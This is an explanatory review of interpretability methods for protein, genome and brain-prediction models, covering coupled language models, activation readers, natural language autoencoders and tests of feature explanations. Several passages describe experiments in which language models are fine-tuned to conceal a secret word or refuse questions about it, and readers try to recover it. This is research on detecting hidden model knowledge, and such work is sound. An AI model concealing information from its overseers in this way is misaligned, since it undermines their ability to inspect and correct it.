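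Copying isn't a good substitute for a coupled model in practice, because it needed a separate list of descriptions for each type of question. When all the lists were merged, its score for general descriptions fell from 76.0 to 25.4. Wu and colleagues therefore propose giving retrieved annotations to a language model as evidence. *ProtQueSt*, a later system that adapts the retrieval to the question, scored 37 percent higher than their method on their benchmark of less familiar proteins.

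*Lost in Tokenization* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of text, which described a protein's domains and the recorded functions of its relatives, as found by standard tools. Language models were given this text with or without the protein itself. Evolla, a coupled model, scored 59.9 out of 100 with the protein alone, 74.0 with the text alone and 70.5 with both. Evolla therefore uses the protein when it has nothing else, but adding the protein to the text made its answers slightly worse.

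Zhuang and colleagues conclude that sequences consistently act as noise, but in their own results DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 did slightly better with the sequence than without it. The text also came close to supplying some of the answers, because the questions were about function, pathway and location in the cell, and the recorded functions of a close relative can include all of these. The experiment shows that language models use written annotations well, but it's a weaker test of whether they could interpret a protein that has no annotated relatives. Evolla scored about 30 percent lower on such unfamiliar proteins than on those similar to its training data.

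To try to exclude memorised answers, Rong, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a newer benchmark, *LiveProteinBench*, from multiple-choice questions about proteins that first became public after 1 January 2025. They used five of its twelve tasks to compare how well five general language models did on these proteins and on proteins released in 2020. GPT-5's accuracy was 66.8 percent on the older proteins and 38.5 percent on the newer ones, and the other four models' accuracy was between 14 and 29 percentage points lower on the newer ones.

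Memorisation probably explains much of this drop, but the comparison exaggerates its effect. Rong and colleagues chose the five tasks on which the models had done worst with the new proteins, so the models were likely to do somewhat better on any other set. Newly described proteins may also be harder, for example because they have fewer well-studied relatives. A release date also excludes only the protein itself, and its close relatives may have been public for decades.

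The coupled models in this benchmark did badly, with 23.0 percent for Evolla and 24.3 percent for EvoLlama. Evolla's score means little, because it produced no answers in the required format. EvoLlama's is more informative. After Rong and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, nearly all its answers had the right format, but its accuracy rose only to 30.0 percent. That is about half the 60.7 percent scored on the full benchmark by GPT-5, which has no protein encoder.

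### From using a representation to explaining it

To explain a single prediction, a coupled model must use the scientific model's representation of that input. If its text stays the same whatever the scientific model computes, the text can't describe the computation for a particular input. The text might still be true by luck, or because it makes a general statement that holds for every input, such as "the model compares the protein with its relatives". BioReason doesn't use the representation on the disease task, and BioReason-Pro makes little use of it on protein function.

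A developer who wants the system to name the right disease has good reason to let the language model rely on the gene's name. That reliance matters only if somebody presents the text as a description of what Evo 2 or ESM3 detected.

A language model's answer can depend on a scientific model's representations without explaining what that model computed. When ChatNT answers "yes" to a question about a splice site, the answer depends on Nucleotide Transformer's representations but describes only the DNA, not how Nucleotide Transformer processed it. BioReason's retrained versions also depended on Evo 2's representations, but probably used them to look up memorised examples.

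Prot2Text-V2 passes both the shuffling test and the conflict test, so its descriptions depend on ESM-2's representation, even when it is given a misleading name. But in the RumiFold comparison, copying the description of the protein with the nearest ESM-2 representation scored higher than Prot2Text-V2 did. Prot2Text-V2 may therefore use the representation to recognise a protein's relatives and then write what the training texts report about them. A language model connected to the zinc model could also pass both tests by recognising a protein's family.

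All of these tests change the molecule or the text about it and keep the scientific model the same. A researcher could instead keep the molecule and text the same and change the scientific model, to test whether the language model describes the molecule or the computation. Suppose one zinc model detects the four residues and another recognises the family, and both give the same protein a probability of 0.95. A language model trained to work with both would receive the protein's representation from one and then from the other. Its two answers should agree if they describe the protein and differ if they describe the computation. Interventions on each zinc model would then show whether each answer matches what that model computes.

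## Can a language model learn to read a scientific model's activations directly?

BioReason and Prot2Text-V2 were trained to write about molecules, not to describe what Evo 2 or ESM-2 had computed. An activation reader, by contrast, is a language model that receives the activations of another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them. Researchers have developed two ways of training such readers, both for targets that are language models. There appears to be no published test of either on ESM, Evo 2, AlphaFold, or a chemistry, weather or materials model, so any claim about what they could do for proteins is an inference from results on English text.

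### Questions with known answers

The first method, LatentQA, comes from Pan and colleagues. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends it. A researcher instructs the target, for example, to talk like a pirate, lets it hold a conversation, and saves its activations. The reader receives these activations without the text, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Because the researcher wrote the instruction, they know the correct answer and train the reader to give it.

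Karvonen and colleagues added two kinds of training data. The first consists of yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the second, the reader receives the activations of up to 20 neighbouring tokens and must write the tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The full training set had about a million examples, and training a reader for Qwen3-8B took only ten GPU-hours.

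The reader is a copy of the target with trained adapters. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, and after an early layer the procedure adds the activation v to the reader's own activation h at that place:

h′ = h + |h| · v ÷ |v|

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so the reader can take activations from different layers even though their sizes vary.

One test used 20 versions of a mid-sized language model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The reader had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, and the word did not occur in the text. The reader named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. Some information must therefore have come from the activations. But most of the reader's answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it answers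 even when its confidence is low.

### Rebuilding the activation from a description

Question-and-answer training works only where somebody already knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

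loss = mean over h of |h − R(V(h))|²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (mean over h of |h − h̄|²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always answering with the average activation gives 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that bring the reconstructor's output closer to the original activation. Both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the early layers. Copies alone produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

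The descriptions have helped researchers form hypotheses. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before any appeared in the response, which suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

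However, many individual statements in these descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims about the theme of a text were true, but only 28 percent of those about named people or things and 24 percent of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. This is sensible advice for a long English text, but reading for themes would be a serious limitation for proteins, because the theme is usually the protein family and the interesting claim is often a detail, such as which four amino acids hold the zinc.

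### Does the answer come from the target?

A reader is a language model with its own knowledge, so if it can tell from an activation that the text mentions the United States, it can answer a question about the currency even if the target hasn't computed anything about dollars. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). On six kinds of factual question, a reader trained with LatentQA answered 64 percent correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1. The same language model also answered 64 percent correctly when given the text instead of the activations. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from these imperfect reconstructions again gave 64 percent on average.

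These results show that the questions earlier work used as evidence for such readers can't establish whether the reader used what the target had computed. It may still have done so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own evaluations, since a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all of them.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, with attributes such as favourite food and sport. A reader without this training scored zero on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, they trained the reader, but not the target, on such biographies, so the activations could not contain the answers. The reader still answered 12 to 45 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since each attribute had at most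 ten possible answers, but a reader that described only the target would have given no answers.

Karvonen and colleagues got a better result with their broader training. They fine-tuned the target on an invented person's biography, then gave the reader activations from a sentence containing only that person's name. Accuracy was about 14 percent for open models, where an untrained reader scored 5 percent, and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Readers can therefore sometimes, but not reliably, report a fact that only the target has learned.

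The descriptions can also reveal information that is in a model's activations but missing from its answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The descriptions made properties of the text easier for Qwen3-8B to report, but they could have done this without describing how it processed the text.

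Bazzani and Mossing also run a test that does concern the computation. Qwen3-8B answers a multiple-choice question wrongly after a misleading hint, and a judge decides from the verbaliser's description whether the hint caused the error. They check the verdict by removing the hint and seeing whether Qwen3-8B's answer changes. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps and then stopped rising, and none of their improvements to the method raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done on a different input. If so, the problem is serious for scientific models, because "the model predicts zinc binding because of these cysteines" is a claim about what the model would output without the cysteines.

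### Readers that stop reporting a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training a reader on the particular model it will examine can make it worse. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, each to conceal one of five words, and trained a reader on each version. In the clearest setting, a reader trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Readers trained on a model with a different hidden word did so 71 percent of the time, and readers trained on a model with the same hidden word only 35 percent. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word.

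A linear probe could still recover the word from the reader's own activations, so the information had reached the reader but did not appear in its output. A plausible reason is that the hidden word was present throughout the reader's training. Since it never varied, it couldn't help distinguish one correct answer from another, and the reader may have learned to ignore it.

A reader for an antibody model could develop the same fault if all its training examples were antibodies. It might describe loops and charges correctly but omit features common to all antibodies, even when the antibody model's prediction depended on them. If a reader doesn't mention a feature, that is therefore weak evidence that the target doesn't represent it, unless a probe has also failed to find it.

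### Why good reconstruction proves so little

In an autoencoder of this kind, a low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that the text describes what the target computes, although a wrong description ought to make the activation harder to rebuild. The activation is a function of the input, h = g(x), where x is the protein sequence and g is everything the target computes up to that layer. If the text identifies x, a sufficiently powerful reconstructor can calculate g(x) from it and achieve a loss of zero. The same text would work just as well for another model with a completely different g.

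Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful round trip from activation to text and back shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but that the text can still misdescribe what the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew of this danger and observed their verbaliser occasionally quoting the input word for word. It could not copy a whole input because its descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens and the inputs were longer. A protein of 300 amino acids would fit within that limit, so a protein reader could copy the entire sequence.

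The text doesn't even have to identify the exact protein. Suppose there are four proteins from two families, and each protein's activation is a single number. The verbaliser names only the family, and the reconstructor outputs that family's average activation.

| Protein | Activation | Text | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, zinc site intact | 5 | "family A" | 4 |
| Family A, one cysteine replaced | 3 | "family A" | 4 |
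| Family B, zinc site intact | −3 | "family B" | −4 |
| Family B, one cysteine replaced | −5 | "family B" | −4 |

The average activation is 0, so the variance is (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) ÷ 4 = 17. Every rebuilt activation is off by 1, which gives a loss of 1 and an FVE of 1 − 1 ÷ 17 = 0.94. That is higher than any FVE Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, even though the text omits the only difference that matters for zinc binding. In real protein models, too, differences between families are probably much larger than the effect of one mutation.

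The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction even when nearly all its claims about the text are false. The post trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one with a warm start on summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the FVE was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second, although 99.3 percent of the second verbaliser's claims were false. Even with the usual warm start, the share of true claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end of training.

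The false descriptions did carry some true information. Claude nearly always quoted the last token of the text correctly, even when it made up the rest, and this detail seems to account for most of the reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment also used a small, older model and little data. Still, the far more truthful Opus 4.6 verbaliser had a lower FVE, 0.61, so a high FVE does not show that the descriptions are true. Bazzani and Mossing saw something similar within single training runs, where descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about methods for solving mathematics problems even as reconstruction improved.

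### What changes for a protein or genome model

In both schemes the reader normally starts as a copy of the target, so it already processes activations of the right kind. ESM2 and Evo 2 don't write English, so a reader for them would have to be an ordinary language model with a projector, as in the coupled models. Li and colleagues tested a smaller mismatch by having Ministral, another language model, read Llama's activations. Average accuracy on the six kinds of question fell from 64 to about 8 percent. A protein model's activations presumably differ even more from a language model's than Llama's do from Ministral's.

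That figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, since RumiFold's projector let Qwen3-8B use ESMC's vectors after enough training. Karvonen and colleagues also mention earlier work in which readers interpreted the activations of different language models. However, one of those studies found that models explained their own computations better than another model's, an advantage that a language model reading a protein model's activations would lack.

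The reconstructor would also change. In the language version, it is part of the target model, so a passage resembling the input puts it into a similar state almost automatically. An English language model given an amino acid sequence would have to learn to imitate ESM2 before it could produce ESM2's activation. Copying out the sequence may therefore be a poor strategy for the verbaliser, even though the sequence fits. A description such as "second cysteine of a mouse zinc finger" would be shorter and easier for the reconstructor to use. The most likely shortcut for a protein verbaliser is to write something like a database entry, which a biologist would find quite convincing.

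The warm start could reinforce this. The obvious replacement for Claude's summaries would be descriptions based on Swiss-Prot. In the Alignment Forum experiments, reinforcement learning quickly removed irrelevant material. When every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from all descriptions within 100 steps. But a family name from Swiss-Prot would help the reconstructor a great deal, so training would not select against it.

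Question-and-answer training would have the same problem as the coupled models if the questions came from a database, because it would reward the reader for being right about the protein even where the target is wrong. Predicting neighbouring tokens is easy to adapt, since the reader could receive activations for ten amino acids and write the next ten, but the answer is again a fact about the input. Questions about the target's own behaviour would be better, such as which amino acid ESM2 gives the highest probability at a hidden position, and how that amino acid's probability changes if the histidine at position 40 becomes an alanine. Running ESM2 can produce millions of such answers with little compute, although Bazzani and Mossing's results on hints suggest that questions about the effect of changing the input will be hard.

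Describing every activation would also produce a lot of text. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every amino acid in a protein of 300 would take 150,000 tokens for one layer. The pair representation of a structure predictor, with 90,000 vectors, would take 45 million. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the amount of text by averaging activations over a stretch of text before describing them. This worked for information spread over the whole stretch, but the secret words of fine-tuned models, which show up mainly at one place, became harder to recover as the stretch grew. Averaging over a long protein may similarly hide information confined to a few positions, such as four zinc-holding amino acids.

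For a genome model, the choice of position matters too. Evo 2 predicts DNA letter by letter, so an activation at a position before a variant can't reflect the variant. A description of that activation would be the same for the healthy and altered sequences.

### Controls for a protein reader

The simplest control is a second reader that receives the amino-acid sequence instead of the activations but is otherwise trained the same way. If both do equally well, the activations added nothing. For proteins, this control is too easy to outperform, because language models extract little from raw sequences. A fairer control would also receive the database entries of the protein's closest relatives. Even if the activation reader clearly outperformed that control, the result would show only that ESM2's activations contain useful information about the protein, much as Qwen3-8B's activations made the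 writer's native language easier to report.

A stricter comparison is to shuffle the target's weights, as Simon and Zou did with ESM-2. The shuffled model's activations still depend on the input, so a reader could learn to recognise proteins from them. If a reader trained on those activations writes nearly the same descriptions as one trained on the real ESM-2's activations, the biology in the descriptions comes from the reader.

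Neither comparison provides a correct answer about the computation. A researcher could create one by planting a rule, as with the secret words and invented biographies. For example, they could fine-tune ESM2 to output "binds" whenever a tryptophan is among the first ten amino acids, then change the sequence to confirm that the model follows the rule. No database contains this rule and no biochemist would guess it, so a reader that outputs it has almost certainly found it in the activations. The reader should train on the original ESM2, not the altered one, because of the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found. Success rates may well be low at first, and a probe for the tryptophan would show whether the activations contained the information.

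A reader for ESM2 might work on such altered versions without further training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that verbalisers transfer to lightly fine-tuned versions of their target models, and that reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest of four models. They also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same input and had the verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the models with a secret word, the description contained that word. Subtracting the original ESM2 model's activation from the zinc model's in the same way would remove much of what both represent about the protein. The difference should reflect what the zinc training added, which bears more directly on whether the model detects the four residues or recognises the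 family.

Editing an activation tests whether its description changes to match. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with word analogies. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Over many such analogies, the expected word appeared in 80 to 87 percent of descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did. When they kept only analogies in which the added word alone never produced the expected word, the expected word still appeared in 77 to 82 percent, so simple association between words doesn't explain the result.

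For a zinc finger, one could take the activation at a cysteine and subtract the direction that a probe associates with metal sites. The language model's description should then stop mentioning the site but still name the amino acid and the family. After a random change of the same size, the description should still mention the site. If the description still mentions a zinc site after the subtraction, the language model has probably inferred the site from the family.

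Researchers can also edit a description and test whether the model's output changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with a description suggesting that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout and reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's original activation changed the rhyme in about half of the attempts. For a protein model, researchers would replace "zinc" with "calcium" and check whether ESM2 then expects fewer cysteines and more aspartates at nearby hidden positions, since aspartate is common in calcium sites.

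Šekrst and Geld object that such a difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it just as it would to a changed prompt. The rabbit experiment could then succeed even if the original description had been wrong. One could test this by inserting "zinc" into descriptions of proteins where the reader never mentioned it, then making the same edit. If ESM2's predictions shift just as much, the experiment shows that "calcium" steers ESM2 effectively, but not whether the reader was right.

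The most informative test uses both the language model's description and the scientific model's prediction. A researcher edits the activation in many ways, runs the rest of the scientific model on each edited activation, and records how the description and the prediction change. If an edit changes the description but not the prediction, the statement that changed may be true of the activation, but it doesn't belong in an explanation of the prediction.

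## Can these explanations reveal science that was not already known?

A feature that responds to something biologists have not yet discovered will probably look like a failure. In Simon and Zou's comparison with Swiss-Prot, a feature for an undescribed kind of binding site would match nothing and score as badly as a meaningless one. The databases also have large gaps. Motifs are short sequence patterns that share a function, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main curated collection contained only about 350 of them as of 2025, because identifying each one takes much laboratory work.

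Predicting a feature's activations from its description doesn't require the database, but it only tests whether the description fits the feature. The pattern might still have no role in the cell. To find out whether it does, a researcher can use the explanation to make a prediction about nature, then take a new measurement that could prove the prediction wrong.

No database entry is needed to test a hypothesis based on an unmatched feature. Suppose the feature is more active in proteins that withstand heat, and someone describes it as "a lysine next to a buried turn". If a lysine in that position helps stabilise proteins, adding one there to a protein that lacks it should raise the temperature at which the protein unfolds, and adding one elsewhere should have less effect.

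### Testing phrases in a brain scanner

The fullest example of this approach comes from neuroscience. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) started with models that predict how a person's brain responds to language. Three people listened to about 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For each voxel, a small block of the brain scan, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the voxel's response from a language model's activations on the same words. Some of these models predict very well, but they consist of weights on thousands of unlabeled activations.

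Generative causal testing first turns a model that predicts a voxel's responses into a short phrase. The researchers ran the model on a large set of one- to three-word expressions and took the 50 with the highest predicted responses. They gave GPT-4 a random 30 of these and asked for a common theme, such as "food preparation". GPT-4 proposed five candidates and wrote new expressions to fit each. The candidate whose expressions raised the model's prediction most became the explanation.

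The prompt did not mention the brain, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have based "food preparation" on what neuroscientists had written about that area. This is an advantage over labelling protein features, where the language model usually receives database entries about the proteins.

In the second step, GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's phrase. The same three people returned to the scanner and read them. The researchers then calculated a score for each voxel:

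driving score = mean response to its own paragraph − mean response to the other paragraphs

They tested 17 voxels per person. Of the 51 scores, 41 were positive, whereas about half would be positive by chance. The average score was 0.2 standard deviations of the voxel's signal, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. The increase was statistically significant in each person.

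The success rate would probably be lower for an average voxel because of how these voxels were chosen. For each person, Antonello and colleagues began with 500 voxels that their models predicted well. They modeled each voxel twice, using two different language models, and kept the 40 voxels on which the two versions agreed most. They then picked 17 by hand to get a variety of phrases.

The stories also contained some of the expressions that had scored highest in the voxel's model, so individual words might explain part of the effect. To check whether the results depended on the chosen voxels, the researchers looked at other voxels with the same phrases. These other voxels had an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the chosen voxels. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on expressions selected for one particular voxel, although voxels with the same phrase probably share many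 of these expressions.

### Known regions and new ones

Antonello and colleagues also applied the method to whole brain regions. In one person, they tested eight regions that neuroscientists had already studied, and each region responded more to its own paragraphs. The phrases mostly fitted earlier findings, such as "body parts" for a region known to respond to bodies. These results show that the method can recover known findings, though they aren't discoveries themselves.

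Three of the regions respond to places, and the stories written for any one of them activated all three. So the researchers searched for phrases that would raise one region's response and lower the other two. "Location names" worked for the retrosplenial cortex and "unappetizing foods" for the parahippocampal place area, but the phrase for the third region still activated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* overstates this result by crediting the method with separating all three regions. "Unappetizing foods" is a surprising phrase for a region named after places, but it comes from one person and describes only how the region differs from the other two.

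The strongest claim to new science is about the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Antonello and colleagues divided it into more than 500 small patches in each of two people and kept those with the most stable explanations. In one person, 47 of 73 patches responded significantly to stories that matched their explanations, and in the other, 21 of 128 did. The patches responded to dialogue, clock times, measurements, or one person noticing another, as in "the guard spotted us". Many of the responding patches were in similar places in both brains, which is good evidence because the researchers fitted each person's models separately.

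GPT-4 found the themes, and new scans supported them. But the same research group ran those scans, on people whose earlier scans had trained the models. To confirm the result, another group would need to find the same patches in other people.

A successful scan also doesn't show that a phrase is exactly right. One voxel responded to a paragraph about birthdays, but Antonello and colleagues think the voxel more likely responds to something more general, such as social gatherings. A birthday party is a social gathering, so the result supports both phrases. Paragraphs about weddings could help distinguish them.

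A short phrase also doesn't capture everything that affects a voxel. Models based on a single yes-or-no question about the text had an average correlation of 0.056 with the brain's responses, compared with 0.104 for the full models.

### Right about the model or right about nature

Ten of the 51 voxels did not respond more to their own paragraphs. Antonello and colleagues checked whether the stories were the cause. They confirmed with a language model that the paragraphs matched their phrases, and the voxel models generally predicted higher responses to those paragraphs. The table gives some results for one person, in standard deviations of the voxel's signal.

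| Phrase | Increase predicted by the voxel's model | Increase measured in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| Birthdays | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |

"Surprise" correctly describes a kind of text that raises the model's output, so it is faithful in that limited sense, but it was apparently wrong about the brain. Antonello and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the voxel models, not from the phrases. Noise could also explain some failures, since a single voxel's response varies a lot between repetitions of the same story. But noise explains the general pattern less well, because voxels tended to respond more strongly to their stories when the two versions of the model agreed more about them.

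An explanation can also be correct about the protein but wrong about the model. In the example of the zinc model that recognises only a protein family, a laboratory could confirm that the four residues hold the zinc, but those residues still wouldn't explain the model's prediction.

This second error may not matter to someone looking for new biology, since a true hypothesis is valuable whatever its source, but it does matter to someone who wants to know when to trust the model's next prediction. A new measurement of nature and an intervention on the model therefore can't replace each other.

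### Heat stability and location in the cell

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used ESM-2 to look for unknown causes of protein properties. They trained autoencoders on the 650-million-parameter version and averaged each feature's strength over each whole protein. They then trained linear probes on these averages, one to predict melting temperature, using measurements of 48,000 proteins from 13 species, and another to predict where in the cell a protein works.

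A linear probe gives every feature a weight, so Adams and colleagues could pick out the features with the largest weights and manually inspect the proteins that activate them. Some of these features corresponded to known causes of heat stability or of a protein's location in the cell. Others had no known function, and the researchers propose that these play roles in unknown mechanisms. They wrote the explanations themselves and present them as hypotheses.

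A large weight is only weak evidence of a cause. Adams and colleagues found that many of ESM-2's features are specific to one protein family, and such a feature could get a large weight simply because that family's proteins are stable. Grouping proteins by sequence similarity before dividing them into training and test sets makes this less likely. Species can create a similar problem, because organisms from hot places tend to have more stable proteins. A feature that reflects their typical use of amino acids could predict melting temperature without marking anything that stabilises a protein. Mutating the positions where a feature is active and remeasuring the melting temperature would help settle whether it marks a cause of stability.

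The probe also had to learn about melting temperature separately, because ESM-2 only predicts amino acids. Even a confirmed mechanism would therefore not explain an ESM-2 prediction. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* avoids this problem by studying a model trained to predict melting temperature. The model's features for high melting temperatures included known factors, such as disulfide bonds, and amino acids that nobody had described as stabilising. Human experts identified these amino acids too, and their stabilising role is still unconfirmed.

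### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

Some viruses that infect bacteria insert their DNA into the bacterial genome, where it is called a prophage. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found a feature, f/19746, that responds to prophages.

Researchers trained an autoencoder on layer 26 of Evo 2 using a billion letters of DNA, then searched for features that were more active in stretches containing a known element than elsewhere. This search mostly finds features for things biologists already know about, including genes, introns and parts of protein structure. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a further check against existing annotations, using the same F1 score by domain as InterPLM. Some features also marked genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data. This is a good test of generalisation,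 but biologists already had the concept of a gene.

Feature f/19746 is more interesting because it is also active outside annotated prophages. Bacteria keep a record of past infections by storing short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences in their CRISPR arrays. The feature was active on these spacers, and it stayed active when Brixi and colleagues replaced them with scrambled sequences. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences.

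The feature stays active on scrambled spacers, which no longer contain the virus's sequence, so it is probably responding to the surrounding repeats. The label "viral DNA" is therefore true of the natural spacers but doesn't describe what makes the feature active there.

The feature was also active in regions that geNomad, a standard detection tool, does not classify as viral. Some contain genes for integrases and invertases, enzymes that rearrange DNA and often occur in prophages. These regions could be undiscovered prophages, but other mobile pieces of DNA also carry integrase genes. Brixi and colleagues, who interpreted the feature themselves, treat the regions as a sign that such features could improve genome annotation.

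Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), an outside group, tested the feature on a larger scale in *LAMBDA*, using 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it marked the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After filtering, its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680, and geNomad scored about 0.79.

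This independently supports "prophage" as an approximate label, but it does not confirm that the unannotated regions are new prophages. Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged outside annotated prophages. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, looked like another kind of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral.

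These candidates came from many models, so they aren't evidence for f/19746 in particular. They suggest that an apparent false positive is sometimes a real prophage but more often something ambiguous. The review relied on recognisable genes, so it could miss an unfamiliar virus. A laboratory could treat the bacteria with a chemical that activates dormant viruses and look for virus particles, although a prophage that has lost essential genes would not produce any.

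### Enzymes with unknown functions

Hu and colleagues tested whether ESMC's features could help identify unfamiliar enzymes. For each of 60 reaction types, they left that type's enzymes out of the training data and had a classifier assign them to one of seven broad classes. The classifier was right 47.7 percent of the time using ESMC's features and 26.6 percent using three-letter fragments of the sequence. They also compare its accuracy with 14.3 percent for random guessing, which is an easy baseline because the largest class makes up 23 percent of their benchmark.

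The features therefore seem to contain chemical information that applies even to reaction types the classifier was not trained on. But the test only simulates discovery, because Swiss-Prot already listed the function of every enzyme in it.

Hu and colleagues also report 169,859 possible enzymes among poorly characterised proteins. They selected these by searching the names of known protein domains for words such as "hydrolase" and "kinase", without using ESMC's features, so the list does not depend on interpreting ESMC. Their counts for the seven enzyme classes add up to only 24,567, which leaves the likely function of most candidates unclear.

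The GPT-5 descriptions of ESMC's features could still suggest experiments. If a protein activates a feature described as the active site of a hydrolase family, a laboratory could test whether the protein breaks the bonds that those enzymes break. Hu and colleagues propose this kind of test but say they have not validated any candidate.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports a possible new blood marker for the disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, the company calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

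Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and its methylation, a chemical marking that affects gene activity. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades' representations of these fragments, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

Goodfire trained an autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and the activity of all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most. It says researchers already use fragment length to detect cancer but had not systematically studied it in Alzheimer's disease.

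The researchers put the result into words themselves and then tested it with a much simpler classifier. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept 11 of the resulting 2,478 numbers. On 25 people from a different cohort, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier based on methylation.

This is the closest of the biological cases to generative causal testing, because the explanation led to a prediction about people outside the training data. But 25 people are too few to establish the result. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the advantage over methylation could be due to chance. The test also came from Goodfire rather than an independent group.

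The AUROC measures how well fragment length predicts the diagnosis, not how well it predicts Pleiades' output. Fragment length could be a sign of Alzheimer's disease even if Pleiades' classifier relied on something else. The evidence that the classifier uses length comes from the gradients and correlations. A more direct test would be to shorten the fragments in the input, keep their methylation as similar as possible, and rerun the classifier.

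The classifier could also rely on length for reasons unrelated to the disease, as Goodfire acknowledges. For example, blood cells break down and release long pieces of DNA when a sample sits too long before processing. If the patients' samples had sat longer than the others, "the model uses fragment length" would be a faithful explanation of the classifier but would reveal nothing about Alzheimer's disease. The second cohort makes such a confound less likely but doesn't rule it out. Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way.
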